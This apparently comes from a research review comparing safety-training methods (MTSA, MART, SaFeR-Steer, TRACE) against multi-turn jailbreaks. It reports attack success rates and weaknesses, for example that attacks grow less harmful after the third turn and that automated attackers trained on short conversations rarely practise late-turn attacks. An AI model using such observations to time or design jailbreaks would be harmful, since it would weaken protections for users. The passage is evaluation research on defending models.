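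The comparison with MART is less reassuring, because MTSA's lead shrank on tests that didn't use its own attacker. The lead was 25 percentage points against that attacker, but 8 on the CoSafe scripts and 4 on single requests. Some of that narrowing is inevitable, because the original model failed less often on the easier tests. But the lead also shrank as a proportion of MART's failures, from about half to between a quarter and a third.

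The attacker's limits also matter. MTSA's training conversations lasted at most five rounds. When Guo and colleagues let the final attacker continue longer, the replies it drew were most harmful in the third turn and steadily less harmful after that. A model trained against such an attacker gets little practice with someone who waits until the tenth turn to attack.

Another weakness of SaFeR-Steer is that the same tutor writes the attacks and scores the replies. If the tutor cannot detect some kind of harm, it will not probe for that harm effectively or penalise it. The protection did carry over to SafeMT, a benchmark the tutor had no part in, but it was weakest in the longest conversations. Training reduced the attack success rate from 25.6% to 6.2% in two-turn dialogues, but only from 33.5% to 20.8% in eight-turn dialogues.

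Static methods can overfit too, through the choice of settings. When Li and colleagues varied the number of tokens that TRACE suppresses in training on Llama-3.1-8B, the average failure rate ranged from 27% to 47%. If they chose the setting using the same attacks that appear in the final results, those results will somewhat overstate how well TRACE works on Llama. Similar settings also gave failure rates of about 27% on two other models, which suggests that the effect is small, but an attack used in neither training nor tuning would be a better test of any of these methods.
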